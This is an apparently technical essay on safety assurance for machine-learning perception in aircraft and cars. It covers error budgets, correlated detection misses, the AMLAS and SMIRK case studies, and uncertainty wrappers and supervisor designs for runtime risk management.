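If the network then misses 10 per cent of the test images, its true miss rate is very probably no higher than 11.2 per cent, still within the limit. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of ε, so setting ε to the whole gap instead of half would cut the sample to about 6,600 images. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for every distribution. With the usual normal approximation, fewer than 7,000 images would be enough even with the smaller ε.

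This reasoning works for images that were not used in training. Pai suggests that the same procedure can also give the size of the training set, but the reasoning fails there because training selects the network that fits those particular images. A bound that accounts for this selection requires far more data. Delseny and colleagues estimate that a typical deep network would need about 10¹⁵ training samples to reduce the gap to 1 in 100,000. By their formula, even a gap of 0.012 would require several hundred million samples.

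### When one miss makes the next more likely

The twelve images show the same sign from almost the same place within little more than a second. If low sun or peeling paint hides the sign in one image, it probably does so in the others. Pai acknowledges that the network's answers are not independent, because successive images are correlated and the network always gives the same answer to the same image.

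At the extreme, the network might miss a sign either in all twelve images or in none. A 10 per cent miss rate per image would then mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Persistently missing one sign in 1,000 would still exceed the limit fivefold. Independent misses already account for 5 missed signs in 100,000, so the network could persistently miss only about one sign in 6,700 and stay within the limit.

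The component can exceed the limit even if the network detects the hard signs some of the time. Suppose that 1 per cent of signs are hard to read and the network misses them in half of the images, but does slightly better than before on the other signs, so that the overall miss rate is still 10 per cent. The component would fail to confirm 39 per cent of the hard signs, and those failures alone would be almost twenty times the limit.

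The formula is also suspiciously lenient when the target becomes stricter. With a limit a million times lower, roughly the step from a minor to a catastrophic failure, the network could still miss about 1.6 per cent of images. By this formula, cutting the miss rate roughly eightfold, from 12.4 to 1.6 per cent, would make the system a million times safer, because it multiplies the miss probabilities for each image together as if misses were independent.

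One of Pai's two arguments for the assumption is that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong. Requirements derived from random misses meet the limit by construction, and any network that performs at least as well will meet it too. This argument fails if "as well" refers to the miss rate per image, because a network that concentrates its misses on a few signs can satisfy the 10 per cent requirement and still miss far too many signs.

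The stronger argument is that Pai uses independence only to write the requirements, and insists that developers must check them on realistic, correlated image sequences. The ten requirements include the original one, that the component miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. A network that persistently misses certain signs would fail that check if the test included enough of them. The 10 per cent figure is then a useful training goal, but meeting it doesn't show that the system is safe enough.

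Another of the ten requirements limits misses to 18.7 per cent of the images in a set of twelve, so at most two. This limit could expose persistent misses, but it's too strict as a pass mark for every set. Even if misses were independent and occurred at the permitted rate of 10 per cent, about one set in nine would have three or more.

The correlation also affects the sample size. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to independent samples, so developers cannot get 26,393 of them by taking twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches to a sign. They would need closer to 26,393 separate approaches. If the component missed no signs in about 35,000 approaches, they could show directly, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that it meets the limit of 2 in 10,000, without assuming anything about successive images. However, a detector that misses 5 signs in 100,000 would usually miss at least one in that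 many approaches and fail the test, and for stricter targets direct testing soon becomes impractical.

How much misses cluster depends on what causes them. Research on road vehicles has found both isolated and consecutive misses. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector loses in one image and finds again in the next, which is close to what the binomial formula assumes. In *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), a car disappears for three time steps in a row, probably because it is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, treats errors due to rain or snow as independent from one image to the next, but not errors due to an oncoming car's reflective surface,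 because the surface stays the same. An engineer could follow this approach for runway signs and estimate a separate miss rate for each cause.

The number of consecutive misses can matter more than the average miss rate. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead above about 75 per cent did not prevent more collisions, and the length of the periods without detection had a much larger effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle, where the tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred 10 per cent of the time, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 1 in 10¹⁴. If the detector were blind to one stopped vehicle in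 1,000, the probability would be at least 1 in 1,000.

Treating images as separate events can also make a system look worse than it is. Oboril and colleagues counted each of their 17 images as a new failure and estimated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. The images came from three episodes, and counting episodes instead would give more than two hours between severe collisions. They acknowledge that duration matters significantly and plan to include it in their model.

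### Why aviation gave software no failure probability

Aviation engineers have long put failure probabilities on hardware but not on software. Hardware parts wear out or break unpredictably, and tests on many copies show how often this happens. A software fault is a design mistake that is present in every copy from the start, and it makes the program go wrong every time the same conditions recur. The guidelines for airborne software therefore don't use failure probabilities. They call for a development process rigorous enough to find and correct mistakes, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe.

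A trained network that no longer learns in use resembles ordinary software in this respect, since the same image always produces the same answer. Delseny and colleagues nevertheless argue that learned models are random by nature and that the standards need to cover random errors in software. Pai locates the randomness more precisely, in the inputs. The network is wrong on certain images, and nobody knows when the camera will produce one of them. The probability of failure is the total probability of those images:

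P(failure) = Σ 1[f(x) is wrong] · P(x), summed over all inputs x,

where f(x) is the network's answer to input x, and the term in brackets counts as 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. One could apply the same formula to an ordinary program with a bug. But engineers who find a bug are expected to fix it, whereas developers of a network expect some errors to remain and can't remove them one by one.

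Once a learned component has a failure probability, engineers can include it in a fault tree alongside the hardware and work out how much error the system can tolerate. They still have to follow a rigorous process as well as meet this numerical requirement. Pai acknowledges that including the component departs from recommended practice, under which fault trees contain only hardware failures. The revised tree gives the network a probability but, in line with that practice, leaves out mistakes in the conventional software of the braking controller and the warning system, so the total covers only some of the ways the alert can fail.

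The miss rate also means something different from a hardware failure rate. A broken camera disables the alert on one aircraft, but if the network cannot read a particular sign at a particular airport, every aircraft with that network is likely to miss it. The fleet might stay within 2 missed signs in 10,000 while the aircraft at that airport have no working alert for that sign. Developers therefore also need to check where the errors occur, because an average does not show this.

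### What the calculation depends on

The limit is valid only if the hazard analysis behind it is correct. The sign detector is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000 because the analysis classifies a missed alert as minor, given that the pilot is also looking. If pilots came to rely on the alert and looked less carefully, that classification and every figure derived from it would be wrong.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue that analysing a model in isolation is not sufficient for safety-critical aircraft functions. Their hypothetical system uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the centre line after landing, and its failure could be catastrophic. They trace hazards from the aircraft's steering, through the subsystem that locates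 the runway, to the network. The design includes a filter that protects against wrong steering by rejecting images unlike the training data. But the network produces no output for a rejected image, and losing the steering data altogether can also be catastrophic. A single error rate for the network would not reveal this conflict.

The test data also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will operate. Paul and colleagues examined networks trained on simulated images of one runway. A network trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, still at least four times the error in any other condition. The full test set had 26,396 images, which happens to be almost exactly the number needed under Pai's calculation, but they all show that one runway.

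*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, sets out when a measured error rate can be used as a probability of failure. The data must be complete and representative, and the labels accurate. The threshold for an unacceptable error must match what would cause a failure. The relationship between inputs and correct answers must not change over time.

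That last condition is why developers have to know the operating domain. In Pai's formula, P(x) describes how often each input occurs, so a new airport, a different camera or an unusually foggy winter can change the probability of failure even though the network stays the same. Pai wants developers to include abnormal and extreme inputs when they define the domain, and to design the system so that the network receives only inputs from that domain. The network also has to stay the same, because the errors the developers counted would soon no longer describe a network that kept learning. The European aviation regulator EASA has proposed rules that, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, would initially bar safety-related systems from learning continuously in use.

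## Reducing uncertainty before deployment

An error budget like Pai's holds only if developers know the conditions in which the system will operate. They can instead try to remove the uncertainty before anyone builds a system around the component, by restricting the operating domain, improving the data and the model, or choosing a simpler method whose important properties they can verify. Burton and Herd (2023) argue in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that developers should acknowledge what remains uncertain and compensate by deploying the system in simpler conditions.

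### Restricting the operating domain

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, a component is acceptably safe if

P(G | A) ≥ AC.

A stands for the assumptions about operating conditions, and G for a guarantee about the output, such as finding every pedestrian within 50 metres. AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantee holds when the assumptions are true.

Restricting the domain changes A but not the component. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog, and one pedestrian in twenty appears in fog. The overall miss rate is about 2 per cent. If the car drives only in clear weather, the rate falls to 1 per cent.

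The formula covers only inputs that satisfy A, so something has to keep the car out of the fog. If the car fails to recognise fog one time in ten and drives on, the miss rate is 1.1 per cent, which is still a large improvement. A restriction helps only if the car or the driver can recognise when it applies.

Restricting the operating conditions reduces all three kinds of uncertainty. Clear images are less ambiguous, which reduces aleatory uncertainty. Developers need to cover fewer conditions with their data, which reduces epistemic uncertainty. An empty country road also has fewer things on it that developers could have overlooked, which reduces ontological uncertainty. Restriction is most valuable against ontological uncertainty, because developers can't set out to collect data on something they haven't thought of.

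### Improving the data and the model

Better data and models mainly reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop-sign detector for British roads as an example. The images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add artificial ones.

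Artificial images have accurate labels, because the simulator records where it placed each object, but they may not resemble the real environment. All of SMIRK's images came from a simulator, and Borg and colleagues concluded that this particularly limited the value of the non-pedestrian examples. Those examples used five geometric shapes, and the objects on a real road are far more varied.

An average can also hide a gap in the data. In SMIRK's final tests, only 1,031 of 208,884 images showed partly hidden pedestrians. The detector alone missed 16 per cent of these, but less than 0.2 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres overall. The 7 per cent limit applied to the average, so the detector passed. More images of partly hidden people might reduce the detector's uncertainty, but some of it is probably aleatory, because an arm at the edge of a single image may not be enough to identify a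 person.

### Choosing a method that engineers can inspect

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues) describes a component that uses tyre noise, picked up by microphones in a car's wheel housings, to estimate whether the road is dry. The car adjusts its chassis accordingly. Classifying a wet road as dry could be dangerous, while the opposite mistake only makes the chassis settings more conservative than necessary.

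The team's method learns a typical sound pattern, or prototype, for each of the two conditions and does not use a neural network. It turns each new sound into a list of features, x, and measures the distance d(x, p) to the dry prototype p. If the distance is below a threshold, the component reports a dry road; otherwise it reports "not dry". A learned formula also shifts the dry prototype to suit the current driving situation.

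Engineers could inspect the prototypes and compare them with what they knew about tyre noise. They could also rule out sudden jumps in the component's behaviour. With the prototype held fixed, changing the features by an amount δ can change the distance by no more than the size of δ:

|d(x + δ, p) − d(x, p)| ≤ ‖δ‖.

A small change to a neural network's input can have a much larger effect. Where this could not happen, the team needed considerably fewer field tests to examine factors such as tyre tread depth.

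The simpler method reduces epistemic uncertainty about how the component behaves between the tested cases, but it can't separate two road conditions that sound the same. It also generalises poorly, because a single dry prototype can't represent completely new types of road surface. In some situations the formula shifted the prototype towards the sound of roads that weren't dry. The team could work around these weaknesses because "not dry" is always a safe answer. SMIRK has no output that is always safe, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to argue that deep networks are robust.

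### Building the assurance argument

Developers then have to show that they have removed enough uncertainty. An assurance argument begins with a claim, for example that a detector meets its safety requirements in a stated domain. Developers split the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result. In Burton and Herd's version, the smaller claims cover the requirements, the data, the design, the measured performance and the measures for handling problems after release.

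Uncertainty can arise when the written requirements don't capture everything people intend. Burton (2023), in seminar slides on the same paper, calls one form of this the "specification paradox", in which developers use machine learning because they can't specify the task, but still have to specify the conditions under which the result is safe.

The component's performance is also uncertain, since a trained model may respond unpredictably to new inputs or to small changes in familiar ones. Finally, the safety argument is uncertain because the estimated failure rate may differ from the rate in operation. A statistically precise estimate doesn't help much if the test images don't represent conditions on the road.

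Burton and Herd look for weak points in individual steps of the argument. They ask whether the assumptions are appropriate, the evidence is trustworthy, and the smaller claims would establish the larger one if they were all true. A pedestrian detector has no full definition of a pedestrian to work from, so one of their remedies is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The system then doesn't need the definition, but a car that brakes for every obstacle will also brake for harmless ones. SMIRK can't use this remedy because its requirements allow it to brake only for pedestrians.

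They are also cautious about checks that reject unfamiliar inputs. Developers can't define "unfamiliar" precisely, and such inputs are rare, so it is hard to show how well a check works.

### What happens when the evidence falls short

The causal model traces a failure to its origin. Suppose the training data contains few people in long coats, and the network learns to rely on visible legs. The network then misses someone in a long coat, and if no later check catches the error, the car doesn't brake. Developers can intervene at any point in this chain by collecting more images, changing the network or adding a check.

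Developers first measure how often the component fails and test it for particular weaknesses. They also measure what share of each type of error the run-time checks catch. If errors occur at rate e and the checks catch a share c of them, the rate of uncaught errors is e(1 − c).

If the result still doesn't support the safety claim, the developers can narrow the operating context, change the model or its training data, or improve the run-time measures, and then repeat the measurements. Which change they choose depends on the type of error. There may be no effective run-time check for missed pedestrians, so the developers have to reduce misses during design. False detections are easier to filter out afterwards, so developers can accept more of them from the network in exchange for fewer misses.

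Burton and Herd add the option of renegotiating the requirement. For example, the system's designers might add a redundant sensor and allow the component a higher error rate. Under the causal model, it is also possible that no amount of repetition will be enough. For many applications, its author expects developers to need a narrower set of scenarios, or a function that is available less often, to make a convincing argument.

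### Where AMLAS puts the decision

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case alongside the component. Paterson and colleagues use the stop-sign detector to explain its six stages.

| Stage | What developers do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the system's | Detect a sign in 95% of images within 80 metres |
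| Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for the model | Reach an average precision score of 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Add artificial images of heavy rain |
| Learning | Train several models and select one | Balance missed signs against false ones |
| Verification | Test the model on data that its developers have not used | Find how much fog makes the score fall below 0.90 |
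| Deployment | Test the model in the system and plan its monitoring | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

AMLAS has no separate stage for deciding whether to accept or reduce uncertainty. Developers make part of the decision during scoping, when they set a limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Verification then shows whether the model is within that limit. If it is, they accept the remaining errors and record why in the safety case. If it isn't, they return to an earlier stage.

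Developers can change the requirement itself. If the detector fails in thick fog, they could collect more foggy images or require it to work only in light fog. The second option is legitimate only if the car stays out of thick fog.

The measurable requirement can also differ from the original one. The precision score combines missed signs, false signs and the accuracy of the detected positions, so a good result on one can offset a poor result on another. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to show that a model with a score of 0.90 also meets each of the original safety requirements.

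### One detector, two outcomes

Borg and colleagues applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK and produced the 34 documents it prescribes. Their final tests included a child, which the network had not seen in training. Of the network's 512 false detections in the images of children, 507 were more than 80 metres away. In most cases, the network had found the child but located it too inaccurately for the detection to count. It also missed 24 per cent of children beyond 80 metres and 0.6 per cent of those closer.

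The distance limit resolved the question, because the requirements apply only within 80 metres. The limit also suits the system, since SMIRK uses the detector in the last four seconds before a collision, and a car at the top permitted speed of 70 km/h travels 78 metres in that time. Someone running towards the car at 15 km/h would be 94 metres away when SMIRK first used the detector, but would be in range 0.6 seconds later. The team set the limit before testing. It would have been much less convincing if they had chosen it after seeing where the errors were.

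SMIRK's detector sometimes mistook cones and pyramids for pedestrians, and the false detections came to 0.21 per cent of images within 80 metres, twice the limit. Narrowing the domain did not solve this problem. The domain officially contains no objects except a pedestrian, but the team recognised that other objects could still appear, and the car can't avoid cones without first recognising them.

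The team therefore relied on a run-time check, the second network that rejects images unlike the training data. It rejected every geometric shape and caught 93 per cent of false detections, cutting their rate to 0.015 per cent. But it also rejected real pedestrians. The miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent, and for partly hidden pedestrians it rose from 16 to 22 per cent. The team accepted the extra misses because 3.2 per cent was still below the 7 per cent limit.

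I would not call the component finished, however. Another written requirement is that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian at most once. With the check in place, 2.3 per cent of sequences had two or more misses, up from 0.13 per cent without it. The team reported a pass because they tested against a limit of 3 per cent instead of the 1 per cent the requirement implies. Under the written requirement, the component should have gone through the loop again.

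### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to reducing uncertainty before deployment is that an open environment always contains something the developers did not anticipate. Rueß (2022) argues in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that current safety engineering can't support the certification of autonomous systems that act and learn in unpredictable surroundings, because it assumes a well-defined operating context and usually a human who can take over. SMIRK's check has a similar limitation. It rejected all the shapes in the tests, but the developers had chosen those shapes, so the result doesn't show how the check would treat an object they hadn't anticipated, such as a mattress that had fallen off a lorry.

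Burton and Herd reply that developers should keep reducing uncertainty after release. They observe the system in use and check the assumptions in the safety argument against what they find. If the observations support the assumptions, the developers can cautiously widen the operating domain. If the observations reveal a new cause of failure, the developers restrict the system or withdraw it until they have a new safety argument. Burton similarly wants the environment to become more complex only as confidence grows.

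Field observation has revealed problems that developers missed. The tyre-noise team used unexplained results from road tests to refine their description of the operating domain. Paterson and colleagues report that a system already in clinical use to help doctors diagnose prostate cancer could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this possibility, and the discovery led to a new assessment. Paterson and colleagues don't report how much the reassessment reduced the risk.

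Rare cases may take a long time to appear. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 20,000 kilometres a year covers 20 million kilometres a year. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100 million kilometres, the fleet will encounter it about once every five years. A larger fleet would encounter it sooner, but would also expose more people to it before the developers could respond.

Developers also have to notice the failure. The detector gives no warning when it misses a pedestrian, so they need an outside sign, such as a driver braking hard for an object that only the radar had picked up. Retraining can also make the model worse at something it used to do well, so Burton and Herd require evidence that an update doesn't unacceptably weaken other safety properties. If SMIRK's developers retrained the detector to ignore cones, they would have to test it again on children and partly hidden pedestrians.

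## Estimating uncertainty during operation and responding to it

When developers fix an acceptable error rate before release, they make a single decision that covers every situation the system will meet. A detector that misses 2 per cent of pedestrians overall may miss a fifth of them in fog, yet the car relies on it equally in all weather. Alternatively, the system can estimate during operation how likely each output is to be wrong. It uses the output if that probability is low enough and otherwise does something more cautious, such as slowing down.

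The argument for this view is as much about performance as about safety. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers who don't know the current conditions have to assume the worst, so the system behaves the same way even when conditions are good. People operating dangerous machinery instead watch the situation, judge their own abilities and adjust.

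To handle uncertainty during operation, a system needs an estimate of it and a rule for responding to it. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, have developed methods for both.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Some models estimate their own uncertainty, for instance by comparing the answers of several networks. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed using separate software around the model to make the estimate. This "uncertainty wrapper" treats the model as a black box, so engineers can use it even when a supplier won't disclose how the model works.

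*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how engineers build an uncertainty estimator based on decision trees. They first list observable factors that could make the model's task harder, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. The system must be able to measure each factor during operation. For rain, it could use a rain sensor or a second network that recognises rain.

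The engineers then run the model on labelled data and record, for each case, the factors and whether the output was correct. From these records, an algorithm builds a decision tree, a sequence of questions such as "Is the pedestrian more than 15 metres away?" The algorithm picks the questions that best separate correct outputs from wrong ones. Each path through the tree ends in a group of situations with similar error rates.

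The error rates in those groups come from the data that shaped the tree, so the engineers replace them. They take fresh data that represents real operation, count the errors in each group, and calculate an upper bound on the error probability at a stated confidence. The simplest case is a group of n independent examples with no errors. If the true error probability were u, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − u)ⁿ. The bound at confidence C is the value of u at which this chance falls to 1 − C:

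u = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

For 200 examples and 99.9 per cent confidence, u is 3.4 per cent. A small group therefore gets a conservative bound even if the model made no mistakes on its examples. During operation, the wrapper measures the factors, follows the tree to the matching group and outputs that group's bound with the model's answer.

This bound applies only within the operating domain, so a second part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the system has left it. For a model trained on German traffic signs, the wrapper can check the satellite position. It can also compare current images with the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a method that measures the statistical distance between a batch of images and the training set, then converts it into an expected error rate using a curve fitted to deliberately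 corrupted images. Batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and batches of house numbers between 0.88 and 1. The developers fitted the curve to batches of 50 images. A camera taking ten images a second needs five seconds to collect that many, but SMIRK has only four seconds before a collision.

A safety engineer can read the tree and object to it, but its estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away, although the task has hardly changed. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on a pedestrian detector in simulated traffic. They drew the calibration weather from ten years of German records and used bounds at 99.99 per cent confidence. They scored each method by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

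A random forest, which averages many trees, scored slightly better than the single tree, at 0.119 against 0.122 (lower is better). But about half of the forest's score came from underestimating the error rate, while that part of the single tree's score was below 0.000001. The other four methods were worse on both counts. For a safety function, the single tree is the better choice despite its jumpy estimates, because an error estimate that is too low makes the system accept outputs it should reject.

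The grouping can also depend on the model's answer. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes a wrapper for a model that classifies blood cells. The wrapper uses one tree for cells that the model assigns to the target type and another for the rest. When the model outputs "lymphocyte", the doctor gets a bound for that answer instead of an average over false positives and false negatives.

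### Four ways to respond

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) derives four designs for responding to uncertainty by combining two choices. The component can supply either a single value with its uncertainty or a distribution that gives an uncertainty for every possible value. The acceptable uncertainty can be fixed or depend on the situation.

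| | Fixed threshold | Threshold depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Single value and its uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| Distribution over possible values | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

An uncertainty supervisor passes the estimated value on if its uncertainty is within the threshold, and otherwise substitutes a default that is safe in all conditions. A safety margin selector goes through the distribution and picks the least cautious value whose uncertainty is still acceptable, so it does not need to discard the estimate.

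In all four designs, uncertainty refers to one failure mode, or specific way of being wrong. If an estimate is dangerous when too low but only inefficient when too high, only underestimates count against the threshold. Groß and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from the probability of failure. An uncertainty of 100 per cent means that nothing is known about whether the output is wrong, whereas a failure probability of 100 per cent means that it is certainly wrong.

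The supervisor needs a safe default to fall back on. The tyre-noise component could default to "not dry", but SMIRK has no safe default. A car with an uncertain pedestrian detector would have to respond earlier, for example by driving more slowly through fog so that it has time to capture more images.

A threshold can depend on the situation because the same error can do more harm in some situations than in others. A rear-end collision at walking pace is less severe than one at 80 km/h, so the system could tolerate more uncertainty at low speed. Designers could abuse this freedom by dividing the driving task into so many narrow situations that each seems too rare to need strict safety measures. Groß and colleagues cite a clause in ISO 26262 that forbids listing situations in such detail that it inappropriately lowers the safety requirements.

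### Keeping a safe distance

Groß and colleagues tested the four designs in a simulation of one vehicle following another. The follower must keep far enough back to stop without a collision if the leader brakes as hard as it can. The required distance is

d = v_F ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / (2b_F) − v_L² / (2b_L),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The formula assumes that the follower is still accelerating at its maximum rate a while it reacts, and then brakes at only its minimum rate b_F. The last term is the leader's stopping distance when it brakes at its maximum rate b_L.

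That maximum depends on the leader's brakes and its tyres' grip on the road. If grip is the limit, b_L equals gμ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. The simulated machine-learning component estimates μ for the leader.

The dangerous error is to underestimate the leader's friction. A leader on a slippery road takes longer to stop, which gives the follower more room, so an estimate that is too low makes the controller follow too closely. At 70 km/h, a leader with a friction coefficient of 0.8 stops in 24 metres. If the component estimates 0.64, as on wet asphalt, the controller calculates that the leader will need 30 metres and leaves a gap that is 6 metres too short. An estimate that is too high only makes the gap longer than necessary.

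Without the component, the controller has to assume the highest friction the leader could have, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1. At that friction, the leader would stop in 17.5 metres. If the true friction is 0.8, this assumption adds 6.6 metres to the gap.

The simulation covers vehicles in an established convoy that travel at equal speeds between 60 and 80 km/h, in weather from dry to freezing rain. The component's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation that ranges from 0.02 on a perfect road to 0.075 on ice. A driver supervises the controller half of the time. The acceptable uncertainty is 1 in 100,000 with supervision and 1 in 1,000,000 without it.

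| How the controller treats the leader's friction | Average distance required, 0.1 s reaction time | Average distance required, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always assumes the worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Uses the estimate with an uncertainty fixed at design time | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
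| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best design shortens the average gap by 4.3 metres at either reaction time. This is about 29 per cent of the gap at 0.1 seconds but only 13 per cent at 0.8 seconds, because the slower reaction adds 18.7 metres to every gap. Road capacity also depends on the length of the vehicles, which Groß and colleagues overlook when they suggest that capacity could rise by about the same percentage as the gap falls. For 16-metre lorries at the slower reaction time, the distance from one front bumper to the next would fall by about 9 per cent.

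### Where the savings come from

Even the plain uncertainty supervisor shortens the gap by about 2 metres compared with the worst-case assumption. Replacing the single value with a distribution saves about another 2 metres, while making the threshold depend on the situation saves only about 0.3 metres.

A supervisor has to use one safety margin for all conditions. Suppose it always adds 0.2 to the estimated friction. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, normally distributed errors require a margin of 4.3 standard deviations, which is 0.09 on a perfect road and 0.32 on ice. On the perfect road, more than half of the 0.2 is unnecessary. On ice, 0.2 is too small, so the supervisor rejects the estimate and assumes 1.1. A selector instead uses the margin required in each condition.

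The threshold also has a small effect because the normal distribution has very thin tails. Tightening it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 raises the margin from 4.3 to 4.8 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.04 on wet asphalt, the assumed friction rises from 0.81 to 0.83, and the gap at 70 km/h grows by about half a metre. Large errors may be far more common in a real component than a normal distribution predicts, in which case a stricter threshold would increase the gap by much more.

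In some conditions the estimate brings no benefit. When the estimated friction is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, adding a margin of 4.3 standard deviations gives 1.33, which is above the physical maximum, so the controller has to assume the worst case, as it would without the component. This happens whenever the threshold is strict and the model is imprecise. For a very accurate model, the threshold hardly affects the distance. A looser threshold in low-risk situations is therefore most useful for a model of moderate accuracy.

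The looser threshold allowed under supervision is questionable in the fast-reacting convoy. By the simulation's figures, a driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds needs a gap of about 29 metres, but the best design leaves about 10. The driver might notice before the leader brakes that the gap looks too short for the weather, but could hardly correct the error afterwards.

The thresholds also apply per estimate, whereas safety targets usually apply per hour. If the component produced ten estimates a second, an uncertainty of 1 in 1,000,000 would allow a dangerously low estimate about once every 28 hours of driving. A collision would also require the leader to brake at full strength at that moment, so the hourly risk of collision is much lower, but the simulation doesn't calculate it. Groß and colleagues leave the link between safety targets and these uncertainties to further work.

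The distances are best read as estimates of what the designs could save under favourable assumptions. Groß and colleagues did not train a friction model or test one on a road. Their simulated component supplies the exact distribution of its own errors, which no real component can do. The stated frequencies of the four weather conditions add up to 465 days a year, so they can serve only as relative weights. The simulation also ignores dependence between errors at successive moments and between errors in different components.

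### Dividing the allowance among several inputs

The follower's controller also needs the leader's speed and the state of both vehicles' brakes. If machine-learning components estimated several of these, the acceptable uncertainty would have to be divided among the estimates, just as the allowed failures are divided among the parts of Pai's runway-sign alert. With a smaller share for each estimate, a supervisor would reject more estimates and a selector would add larger margins.

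A fixed division wastes some of the allowance. Suppose the total allowance is 10 in 10 million, split equally between friction and speed. At some point the uncertainty is 6 in 10 million for friction and 1 in 10 million for speed. The supervisor rejects the friction estimate because it exceeds its share of 5, even though the combined uncertainty of 7 is within the total allowance.

Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying the threshold to the calculated distance. Unused allowance for one input can then cover another. But the software that calculates the distance would have to handle distributions as well as numbers, and account for errors that occur together. Heavy rain, for example, might spoil both the friction estimate and a camera's speed estimate. Adding the two uncertainties is still safe in that case, because the probability that at least one input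 is wrong can't exceed their sum. Combining them less cautiously requires knowing how the errors are related.

### Errors that persist from one image to the next

A year later, much of the same team studied the dependence over time in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023). They tested a network that classifies German traffic signs as a car approaches them, using sequences of ten images per sign with artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. After each new image, the system takes a majority vote over all the network's answers so far. The network was wrong on 7.9 per cent of single images, and the vote after the tenth image was wrong on 3.7 per cent of signs.

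The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty of the vote is to multiply the uncertainties of the individual images. Ten images with an uncertainty of 8 per cent each would give roughly 1 in 100 billion. The true error rate was much higher, at 3.7 per cent, because a dirty lens or a low sun affects the whole sequence. Taking the highest of the ten uncertainties avoids this overconfidence but loses most of the benefit of extra images. Taking the lowest tends to select whichever estimate is too optimistic.

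In addition to rain and the other factors, the new wrapper's decision tree uses four facts about the sequence: the share of earlier answers that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers the network has given, and the total certainty of the agreeing answers. The tree learns from data how much an additional image should change the uncertainty estimate, so the wrapper doesn't have to assume independence. Its squared-error score was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for multiplication and 0.066 for the original wrapper on single images. The share of agreeing answers and their total certainty were enough to achieve this result.

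The lowest bound this wrapper could give was 0.72 per cent, at 99.9 per cent confidence, and it applied to 66 per cent of cases. This is a considerable improvement on the network's error rate of nearly 8 per cent on single images, but it is 720 times the looser threshold in the vehicle-following simulation. A supervisor with that threshold would reject every output, so the system would always fall back on its default.

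The tasks differ, and a better network would get lower bounds, but the amount of data also limits how low the bounds can go. By the formula for groups without errors, a bound of 1 in 100,000 at 99.9 per cent confidence requires about 691,000 independent examples in a single group, and a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 requires ten times as many. Gerber and colleagues had 402,040 examples for calibrating their entire pedestrian wrapper. Whether the bounds can be trusted also depends on how well the calibration data represent real operation.

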